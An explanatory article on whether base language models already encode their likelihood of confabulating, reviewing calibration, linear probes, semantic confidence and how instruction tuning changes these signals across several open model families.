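# Whether a base language model already encodes its own likelihood of confabulating, and how instruction-tuned models compare

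## What it would mean for a base model to know it is confabulating

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers make assistants such as ChatGPT by training a base model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Both kinds of model confabulate, which means they produce fluent, specific answers that are wrong because the model lacks the fact or fails to retrieve it. Researchers have found signals in language models' output probabilities and internal activations that partly predict these errors. It is less clear whether the base model already has these signals as a by-product of learning to predict text, or whether the later training creates them.

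People sometimes ask this about an "untrained" model, meaning one that has not been fine-tuned. A network with no training at all has random weights and produces random text, so it has learned no facts that it could get wrong.

### From base model to assistant

Language models read and write text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, over trillions of tokens, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

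Post-training is all the training after that, usually done in stages, and it produces an instruction-tuned model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score comes from either a program that checks the result or a second model trained to predict which answers people like.

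Post-training is much smaller than pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives an example of a model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on about 0.6 billion. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models have fully public training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9 days, which included repeated runs to find good settings.

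The two phases are less separate than their names suggest. Before any post-training, Olmo 3 goes through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, in which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning. A recent base model may well have seen a good deal of assistant-like text, so a signal in it may not come from ordinary web pages. The instruct model also reflects more than one stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct starts from a model that has already had SFT on reasoning traces. A difference between "base" and "instruct" in that family could therefore come from any of several stages, and intermediate checkpoints are needed to tell which.

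A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with another question, as an exam paper would. To get an answer, researchers use few-shot prompting, which puts several solved questions in the same layout before the new one, making an answer the most likely continuation. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that instruction tuning changes a model's weights while examples in the prompt do not, so a few-shot prompt still tests the base model. But if every example has a confident answer, "I don't know" becomes an unlikely continuation whatever the model's internal state. Base models also often write filler before they answer, even when the prompt asks for a short answer, so a signal can seem absent because it was measured too early.

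### Why the origin of the signal matters

If pretraining already produces a usable signal that predicts the model's errors, post-training only has to connect it to behaviour, for instance by teaching the model to write "I don't know" when the signal is strong. This might take only a modest amount of data, and the behaviour should probably generalise to topics outside the training examples, because the signal already covers them. Otherwise, post-training has to create the signal from examples of what the model does and does not know, and there is less reason to expect it to work on other topics.

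This is a special case of a wider dispute over the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns what it knows during pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and a style. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tests the hypothesis on other judgments and shows that post-training can strengthen or weaken the connection between a model's internal state and its answers. Post-training made several models' answers about negated statements match a truth signal already present in the base models. But on average it made models worse at saying whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, even though their internal states separated the two well.

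Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule guessing is never worse than abstaining, so developers who optimise for such benchmarks may be training their models to override whatever uncertainty signal exists. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its probability p of being right is above 0.9. But a model can follow this rule only if it has a usable estimate of p for each question.

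### What counts as confabulation

"Confabulation" is a narrower term than the more common "hallucination". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, in response to identical instructions. They distinguish confabulations from errors a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

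Kalai's birthday is a clear example of an arbitrary fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The distinction matters for self-knowledge because a model that has absorbed a popular misconception may treat it like any other well-attested fact, with no internal sign that it is wrong. Most experiments nevertheless count every wrong answer, including these misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues do this too when they score their detector, and say their results are therefore a lower bound on how well it finds confabulations proper. This reasoning doesn't automatically apply to other detectors, since some can also pick up consistent errors. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) uses "hallucinated" and "incorrect" interchangeably,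 and for short answers it marks a response as incorrect when the text contains none of the accepted answers.

Coarse grading is especially misleading when one of the models being compared has learned to decline questions. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested a small instruction-tuned model on 784 questions and counted 235 correct answers, 402 wrong answers and 147 refusals. A grader that only looks for the right answer would count the refusals as errors, even though a model that recognizes that it doesn't know the answer should refuse.

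For a single question, a model's likelihood of error can be defined as the share of wrong answers among many sampled from it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic mostly of models with pretraining only, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) use the share of correct answers as the ground truth for whether the model "knows" the answer. Many later experiments record only whether the single most probable answer is right or wrong. This takes less compute, but it doesn't distinguish a model that gives thirty different birthdays from one that gives the same wrong birthday thirty times.

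### Three senses of "knows"

"Knows" is a loose word to use of a network, and experiments on self-knowledge test at least three different things under it.

The weakest requirement for a model to know it is confabulating is that its answer probabilities match its accuracy. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives 70% probability are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days forecast to have a 70% chance of rain. In multiple-choice questions, researchers can read the probabilities directly from the answer letters. Free-form answers are harder because "Washington" and "George Washington" split the probability of one answer. Researchers therefore have to group answers by meaning before they check calibration, which is then called semantic calibration.

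Knowing that it is confabulating could also require that an outside observer can predict the model's errors from its internal activations. For each token of the prompt, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, and the model produces its next token from the last token's state after the final layer. Qwen3-1.7B, the main model in Kazei's study, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per state. Kazei records the states at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates anything.

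A linear probe is a small classifier that reads such a state. It multiplies each number in the state h by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and squashes the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

To build an own-error probe, researchers let the model answer a few thousand questions, grade the answers, fit w and b on one part of the data and test on the rest, leaving the language model itself unchanged. If the probe works, some direction in the space of hidden states separates upcoming errors from upcoming correct answers. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cognitive Dissonance* that this doesn't show the model uses that direction. It also doesn't show that the hidden state contains any information beyond the question. The probe may have learned that the model tends to answer questions about obscure people wrongly,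 which a classifier could learn from the question's text alone.

The strongest requirement is that the model can report its uncertainty in its own output. It could state a percentage, say "I don't know", or assign a probability to the word "True" when a prompt shows it an answer and asks whether the answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues call this probability P(True). They also fine-tuned models with an added classification head to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. Success at this task shows that a model can learn to make the prediction, but it is weaker evidence about the original base model than P(True) or a linear probe, because the fine-tuning may have created part of the ability being measured.

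A model can have one of these abilities and lack another. Liu and colleagues compared the answers of two models with only pretraining, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, to those of linear probes on the models' hidden states. On CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time, about chance, while the probe was right 71.0% of the time. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the gap was under one percentage point. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because they were trained on many labelled examples and the models answered without any.

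### Calibration and discrimination

Two metrics recur in this literature. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy, where zero is perfect. Kadavath and colleagues compute it by sorting predictions by confidence into ten equal-sized bins and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

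Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and gives 60% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same confidence. Its confidence therefore doesn't help identify the 40 wrong answers.

Now suppose a model also gets 60 right, but gives 99% confidence to each right answer and 91% to each wrong one. Every wrong answer ranks below every right one, so the AUROC is 1. The model is still terribly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.37, because the answers at 91% are never right. The percentages are badly misleading if taken at face value, but a threshold of 95% would catch every error.

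The overconfident model is much easier to fix. A few graded examples are enough to learn that 91% should be read as "wrong", whereas no relabelling of a constant 60% can tell two answers apart. AUROC is therefore usually more informative than calibration about whether a signal exists. Calibration is still relevant, because a model that is calibrated at several different levels of confidence must also discriminate. If a model gives 90% to half of 100 questions and 30% to the other half, and is right at those rates, it still gets 60 right, and its AUROC is about 0.81.

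### Four targets that look alike

Papers on "truthfulness" or "knowledge awareness" in hidden states often predict different things. One of Kazei's test questions asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, and Qwen3-1.7B confidently names somebody else. Around this one question there are four properties that a probe could try to read:

- The truth of a supplied statement. The researcher writes "Rod Steiger won the award" and the probe has to say whether that is true. The candidate fact is already in the text, so the model only has to recognise it.
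- The answerability of the question. This question has an answer. A question about the 1890 ceremony would not, for any model or person, since there was no such ceremony.
- The familiarity of the entity, i.e. whether the person or thing in the question turned up often in training. The Academy Awards certainly did.
- The wrongness of the model's own answer.

In this case, the statement is true, the question is answerable and the entity is familiar, but the model still answers incorrectly. Only the last of these properties concerns the model's likelihood of confabulating. The others correlate with it, often strongly, so they are easy to confuse.

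A test set that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions can hide the difference between detecting unanswerable questions and detecting what the model doesn't know. Suppose a model tries to answer 100 questions, half of them unanswerable. It necessarily gets the 50 unanswerable ones wrong, and it gets 30 of the other 50 right. A probe that detects unanswerable questions perfectly, but nothing else, has an AUROC of about 0.86 for predicting the model's errors. On the answerable questions alone, where errors depend on what the model knows, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

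Judging whether a statement is true and predicting one's own errors overlap in a different way. When Kadavath and colleagues show a model its own answer and ask whether it is true, the model cannot distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens someone else supplied, so formally it is judging a supplied statement. This judgment does predict the model's errors, but only after the answer is written. A signal that the model is about to confabulate has to be present before then.

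General difficulty is the hardest confound to rule out. Kadavath and colleagues concede that a model trained to predict its own success might be learning how hard a question is for anyone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) handles this by separating comparisons across questions, where a probe can succeed by recognising the hard ones, from comparisons between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, where difficulty is constant. This control needs several sampled answers per question, and it can't be applied to a probe that reads the hidden state before the answer begins, because that state is the same for every sample.

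## Whether a base model's answer probabilities match its accuracy

In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI published calibration plots for the model before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and post-training made the match noticeably worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots in arguing that calibration error is usually small after pretraining. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on GPT-4 because OpenAI has not released its weights, but they can run it on open models, whose developers often release base and instruction-tuned versions together.

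### Multiple-choice questions in open models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, ran the comparison on six such pairs. They used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and read the probabilities of the letters A to D directly from the model. According to the paper, earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in a chat layout, so the layout itself could have caused the worse calibration. To check this, they ran each instruction-tuned model twice, once with the plain prompt that the base model got and once inside its chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into turns. The expected calibration errors were as follows:

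| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The average error is 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the instruction-tuned models with the plain prompt and 0.22 with the chat template. Most of the gap therefore comes from the changed weights, and the template adds a little. The size of the effect varies a lot between families. With the chat template, the error of Llama 3.1 70B is about twice that of its base model, while the error of Gemma 3 4B is nearly seven times as large. (These errors count the probabilities of all four options, so they aren't comparable with figures from papers that only count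 the chosen one.)

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 71.8% of MMLU questions correctly before instruction tuning and 71.7% after, but its calibration error rose from 4.4% to 21.3% because the tuned model put far more of its probability on a single option. The paper tested three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on three benchmarks, and calibration error was higher after tuning in all nine cases, though for Llama-3.1-8B on easy science questions it rose only from 8.0% to 8.5%.

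There is some evidence against a general rule. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on sorting users' messages by what the user wants. Instruction tuning made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three. In one of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.066, although the same pair got worse on all three of Proskurina's benchmarks. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had a very high error of 0.396. The study used an approximate measure of confidence taken from free text and gave the models no solved examples, so the base models may have struggled with the task's format more than with the task. The claim that base models are calibrated therefore applies at most to base models with a suitable prompt.

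### Measuring confidence in a free-form answer

Multiple choice is also a poor test of confabulation, because the right answer is among the options. A model that could never have produced the name Rod Steiger might still pick it from a list of four. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, Apple, 2025) tested calibration on questions where the model has to supply the answer itself.

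For each question, the researchers put five solved examples in the prompt and sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, which draws tokens with the probabilities the model assigns. They reduced each answer to a short standard form, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" both became "Paris". For mathematics, text matching was often enough. For trivia, a separate model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, judged whether two answers meant the same thing, and they grouped the answers accordingly. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7.

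Each question is also marked right or wrong, depending on whether the largest group matches the reference answer. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that, for example, the largest group is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 0.7. Nakkiran and colleagues summarise the mismatch with a smoothed version of expected calibration error, which replaces hard bins with a moving average about 0.05 wide and has the same scale.

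Under this definition, only the model's most common answer is graded, and a user may see a different one. Suppose a calibrated model has a confidence of exactly 0.7 on every question. Its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions, and on those a single sample gives that answer with probability 0.7. On the other 30%, a single sample is right with probability at most 0.3. Overall, a single sample is right between 49% and 58% of the time, even though the model counts as perfectly calibrated at 70%.

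Estimates from 50 samples are also slightly noisy, with a standard error of about 0.06 for a true share of 0.7. When confidence is very low, the estimate tends to be too high, because which answer appears most often in the sample is partly due to chance. If a model spread its answers evenly over 365 dates, each date's true share would be 0.3%, but at least two of the 50 samples would almost certainly match (the birthday problem), making the estimated confidence at least 4%. Biases of this size don't threaten the main results, but a measured error of 0.02 or 0.03 is about the lowest to be expected from this method on hard questions.

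### Results for base models, instruction-tuned models and written-out reasoning

The study covers over 650 combinations of model, dataset and answering style. The models come mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The two factual datasets are TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the latter made up of questions chosen because they were hard for OpenAI's models. The two mathematical datasets are GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct, which contains mostly competition-level problems. Nakkiran and colleagues asked the models to answer in a single word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, after writing out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning).

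On all four datasets, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated. On OpenMathInstruct, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031. Calibration was about as good for full-sentence answers as for single-word answers, even though the example sentences varied in structure so that the model would phrase the same answer in many ways. This suggests that the calibration applies to the meaning of the answer.

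Size made surprisingly little difference to calibration. Models with less than a billion parameters were often as well calibrated as much larger ones, and accuracy did not correlate with calibration error among base models answering directly. In at least one exception, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a high calibration error on GSM8K when it answered in sentences. Earlier multiple-choice experiments, including those of Kadavath and colleagues, had found that larger models were better calibrated. The two findings are compatible because a small model that rarely answers correctly can be calibrated if it spreads its probability across many answers.

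Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence. On OpenMathInstruct, the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models of the same three sizes had calibration errors of about 0.5 when answering in full sentences and about 0.95 when answering in single words. An error of 0.95 requires a model to give the same answer in nearly every sample and be right on at most about 5% of the questions, which would be odd for a model whose base version is calibrated on the same problems. Nakkiran and colleagues mention that Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning when asked for one word, and that the researchers used a rough length limit to remove such responses. The 0.95 figure may therefore partly reflect failures to follow the format or to extract the answer.

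To see which part of post-training harms calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on instructions, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the SFT version stayed closer to the base model. This would be expected if the training objective matters, because SFT, like pretraining, maximises the probability of given text, whereas DPO pushes the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers apart. But they tested only one lineage, and a different SFT dataset could have given a different result. In the abstract of the 2025 preprint, they attribute the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning". The abstract of the later conference version has "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, which is safer because DPO isn't reinforcement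 learning in the usual sense.

Chain-of-thought reasoning worsened calibration in mathematics even for base models. On OpenMathInstruct, the calibration errors of the three Qwen3 base models rose from below 0.04 to between 0.20 and 0.23, and the models became underconfident. On GSM8K, a base model's reasoning goes wrong in many ways across the 50 samples, so the most common final answer may have only a modest share even though it is almost always right. Instruction-tuned models with chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct.

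### Why predicting text would produce calibration

The pretraining loss scores one token at a time and contains no term for the meaning of a whole answer. Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with how a miscalibrated model could lower its loss.

Take all the questions on which a model has a confidence of 0.7, and suppose that its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. There is a simple way to lower the loss. Whenever the confidence is 0.7, multiply the probability of every string in the largest group by a constant $e^{\tau}$, then rescale all probabilities so that they add up to 1. A confidence of $q$ becomes

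$$q' = \frac{q\,e^{\tau}}{1 - q + q\,e^{\tau}}$$

To bring 0.7 down to 0.6, the shift τ has to equal the difference in log-odds:

$$\tau = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} - \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.405 - 0.847 \approx -0.44$$

The multiplier is then about 0.643, which reduces the 0.7 to 0.45. The other answers still total 0.3, so the new sum is 0.75, and dividing 0.45 by 0.75 gives 0.6.

The loss on a question is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. On 60% of the questions the correct text lies in the largest group and has become less likely. On the remaining 40% it lies outside and has become more likely. On balance the loss falls by

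$$0.6\,\log\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\,\log\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

nats per question (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms).

The general case isn't much harder. If the model's accuracy at confidence $q$ is $a$, then the loss after a shift of τ is, up to a constant,

$$L(\tau) = \log(1 - q + q\,e^{\tau}) - a\,\tau$$

The slope of the loss at τ = 0 is $q - a$, the gap between confidence and accuracy. Because the loss is convex in τ, some shift can lower it if and only if this slope is nonzero. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for any way of grouping answers: a model is perfectly calibrated over the groups if and only if no rule that adjusts the largest group's probability according to its confidence can reduce the loss. They call this property local loss optimality.

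The reduction in loss from correcting a model's confidence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Correcting a confidence of 0.62 to 0.60 would reduce the loss by only about 0.0008 nats, about 27 times less than correcting 0.70 to 0.60. Pretraining should therefore remove large mismatches long before small ones, and a residual error of one or two percentage points would not count against the theory.

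The proof doesn't establish that real models are locally optimal in this sense. Nakkiran and colleagues instead assume that pretraining finds every reduction in loss that is easy for the network to learn. Błasiok and colleagues had earlier proved something similar in a simpler setting. They showed that if a small network can represent a family of adjustments, then minimising the loss over slightly larger networks produces a model whose loss those adjustments can barely reduce. The assumption fails for many image classifiers because developers, who care about accuracy rather than loss, often keep training after the loss on new data has started to rise. Language model developers watch the loss and stop before that happens, which may be why base language models are more reliably calibrated than image classifiers.

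It also has to be easy for the network to make the adjustment, and here the argument comes closest to self-knowledge. A language model can't reweight whole answers directly. It can only change the probability of the next token. The paper shows that the required change has a simple form:

$$p'(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[\,1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g_i\,\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z_{<i}$ is the answer so far, $z_i$ is a candidate for the next token, and $g_i$ is the probability that the finished answer will fall into the largest group if the model writes $z_i$ now. In the example, a token that commits the model to the favoured answer ($g_i = 1$) has its weight multiplied by 0.643, while a token that commits it to another answer ($g_i = 0$) keeps its weight. An opening word like "The", which doesn't commit the model to any answer, has $g_i = 0.7$, so its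 weight is multiplied by 0.75.

So a network that has these values of $g_i$ available, including its overall confidence before it writes anything, needs only a small extra circuit to correct its miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that such a circuit exists, but not that training would produce it or that base models have the values available. Their full claim is a conjecture, supported by experiments, that a base model will be calibrated whenever it can easily predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone.

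The conjecture explains the pattern of results fairly well. When a base model reasons step by step about a hard problem, it usually can't predict its final answer at the start, so it lacks the information for the adjustment. Reinforcement learning and DPO optimise something other than the probability of given text, so making a miscalibrated model calibrated may not improve its score on the training objective. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in these cases, though it doesn't rule it out.

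Whether a base model's confidence matches its accuracy on factual questions also depends on whether its training text is accurate. The loss measures how well the model predicts that text, true or not, so a model lowers its loss by being confident in a common misconception. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore say they would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built from common misconceptions, though they did not test it.

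### Can a base model predict its own answers?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested a consequence of the conjecture with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. They sampled 50 answers to each GSM8K question from a base model, kept only the final answers, and trained an adapter to produce these immediately. For answers with chain of thought, the adapter had to give the result the reasoning would have reached, without the reasoning. The adapter was trained to match the model's own answers, right or wrong, so the test needs no answer key.

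They measured success on 2,000 questions held out from training, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adapter's distribution of answers and the model's own. The divergence is zero when the two match perfectly. They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three answering styles, and compared the divergence with the original model's calibration error.

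Models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. Divergence and calibration error were both high in the cases with chain of thought and in the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences. This last case is the most interesting because it shows the relationship also holds for a model that answered directly. Apart from it, the result mostly restates the difference between reasoning and not reasoning, and it rests on 15 points from one model family and one dataset. Many other properties of a task also change when a model reasons at length, and any of them could cause the miscalibration.

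The adapter is also trained, so as with the fine-tuned P(IK) predictor of Kadavath and colleagues, it's unclear how much of the signal was already in the base model and how much came from training. If a small adapter quickly learns to predict the model's answers, the information was probably easy to extract from the base model. But an adapter can learn a good deal from GSM8K's thousands of training questions with 50 sampled answers each, so the test doesn't show that the untouched base model contains a confidence signal.

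### From calibration to self-knowledge

The results above do not show that a calibrated base model encodes how likely it is to be wrong.

Calibration is a property of averages over a set of questions. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on 100 questions, half about famous films and half about minor politicians, and is right on 90% of the film questions and 50% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated on the set, but its confidence is too low for films and too high for politicians. By the loss argument, pretraining should favour correcting this if the model can tell the two topics apart, because adjusting its confidence separately for each would save about 0.10 nats per question, much more than in the earlier example. Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theorem to several distributions along these lines, provided that the model can easily recognise which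 distribution a question comes from. Whether base models are calibrated within narrow topics still has to be tested, and errors averaged over a whole dataset can't show it.

A perfectly calibrated model may still discriminate poorly between its right and wrong answers. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, stress that calibration and discrimination capture distinct aspects of uncertainty. For a perfectly calibrated model, AUROC depends only on how widely the confidences spread. It is 0.83 if they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but only 0.57, hardly better than guessing, if they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. Nakkiran and colleagues report calibration errors and not AUROC, so their headline result doesn't show how many individual errors could be detected from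 the model's confidence.

An observer computes semantic confidence by running the model 50 times, grouping the answers by meaning and counting each group. In any one run, the model produces one answer and has no access to the other 49. Its semantic confidence could therefore match its accuracy even if nothing inside the model represents that confidence. The model does compute next-token probabilities from its hidden state, and these depend on the question. But in a free-form answer, the first-token probabilities may mostly reflect phrasing, such as whether to begin with "It" or "The". The confidence over meanings is implicit in the probabilities of all the complete answers the model might write.

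Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. When the whole answer is one letter, the hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities of A, B, C and D. If a base model is calibrated on these questions, that state must therefore contain information about how likely the model is to be wrong, in a form the output layer can use. However, the options are supplied, so this information is only about recognising an answer.

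On free-form questions, a base model without any fine-tuning carries an estimate of its own likelihood of confabulating if its distribution of answers matches its accuracy and its internal state summarizes that distribution before the answer begins. The sampling experiments are strong evidence for the first condition in base models. The evidence for the second is the theoretical argument, which has unproved steps, and a LoRA test on one dataset. If both conditions hold, the estimate covers at least the errors that show up as disagreement between samples. It would miss a wrong answer that the model gives every time, and instruction tuning may make such answers more common.

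### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Kalai and colleagues show with an argument that, for a base model, calibration comes closer to implying a high rate of confabulation than a low one.

They treat a base model as a probability distribution $\hat p$ over plausible statements, which divide into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. They assume that the training data contain no errors at all. Then they set a classification task called Is-It-Valid, in which half the test statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that this classifier gets wrong, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

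$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term δ measures miscalibration in a weak sense. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the share of training text those statements make up. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small after pretraining, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues later gave. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a factor and then rescale. The slope of the loss at a factor of 1 equals the difference between the two totals, so when δ is large, even this crude adjustment would lower the loss.

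Birthdays show how the bound works. Suppose a model has to state the birthday of someone whose date of birth never appears in the training data. One date is right, 364 are wrong, and there is no pattern to learn, so the model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every statement invalid. It is wrong about the valid half, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ equal to 0.5. With δ at zero, the bound implies that at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the generated dates are wrong. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

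The model could avoid all these errors by always writing "I don't know". But if that sentence is rare in the training text, giving it a probability of 1 makes δ close to 1, and the lower bound falls to about zero. Such a model has a much higher pretraining loss, so pretraining would push it back towards producing dates.

An earlier result by Kalai and Vempala (2024), which Kalai and colleagues recover as a special case, gives a rough minimum for how common such errors should be. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning builds on a statistical method of Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which estimates the total probability of unseen things from the number seen exactly once.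 If many birthdays appeared only once, many more probably never appeared.

These are lower bounds under idealised assumptions, and they apply to facts without a pattern. A base model could still distinguish the birthdays it has learned from those it hasn't. In the example, the model gives a learned birthday a high probability and spreads probability over the whole year for an unknown one, so 50 samples would easily separate the two cases. The three different dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday look like draws from such a fairly flat distribution, although that was a post-trained model and three draws aren't many. A user who sees only one draw gets a specific date in either case and can't tell from the text whether it was learned or invented.

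## Telling true statements from false ones before and after fine-tuning

Linear probes on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the two base models that Liu and colleagues tested, sometimes judged factual claims better than the models' own answers did. Liu and colleagues found that in many cases this was because the probes were better calibrated on uncertain claims, without finding more answers that were both correct and confident. This explanation is more mundane than the one some researchers had drawn from such gaps, that language models "lie". The 2023 result is some evidence that a base model's hidden states contain more information about its uncertainty than its answers do, although the probes owed part of their calibration to the labelled examples they trained on.

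That study didn't include a tuned version of either model, so it couldn't show what fine-tuning changes. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*.

### Computing a truth direction

Du and colleagues gave each model short statements such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India" and "The city of Kozhikode is in the United States". They recorded the hidden state at the last token, averaged the states for the true statements and for the false ones, and subtracted:

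$$t = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}}$$

The truth direction, t, is computed from simple averages. It serves as the weights of a linear probe that classifies new statements. Because t is not fitted, the probe is less likely to overfit.

The researchers chose the layer by causal tracing, in which they run a model on a false statement, replace one hidden state with the corresponding one from a matching true statement, and check whether the output moves from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". For Llama, they chose layer 12 of 32. The maps of influential layers and tokens were nearly identical in the base and instruct versions, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements tested. Hidden states from a base model nearly always worked when transplanted into the tuned model, but the reverse often failed. This suggests that post-training keeps the old representations of facts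 and adds new ones.

The paper describes the prompt inconsistently. The main text describes a four-shot prompt, with two true and two false statements labelled "TRUE" and "FALSE" before the statement to be judged. The appendix says the researchers computed the direction from bare statements and used the four examples only to steer the models' answers. In both accounts, the base and tuned models read the same plain text.

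Du and colleagues gave the base and instruct models the same text, which is a strength. If they had given the base model plain statements and the tuned model a chat prompt, the prompt alone could have made the directions differ. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes trained with and without an instruction to judge correctness, and on factual recall the two directions were almost orthogonal in the early and middle layers. However, Du and colleagues didn't test the instruct models in the chat format people normally use.

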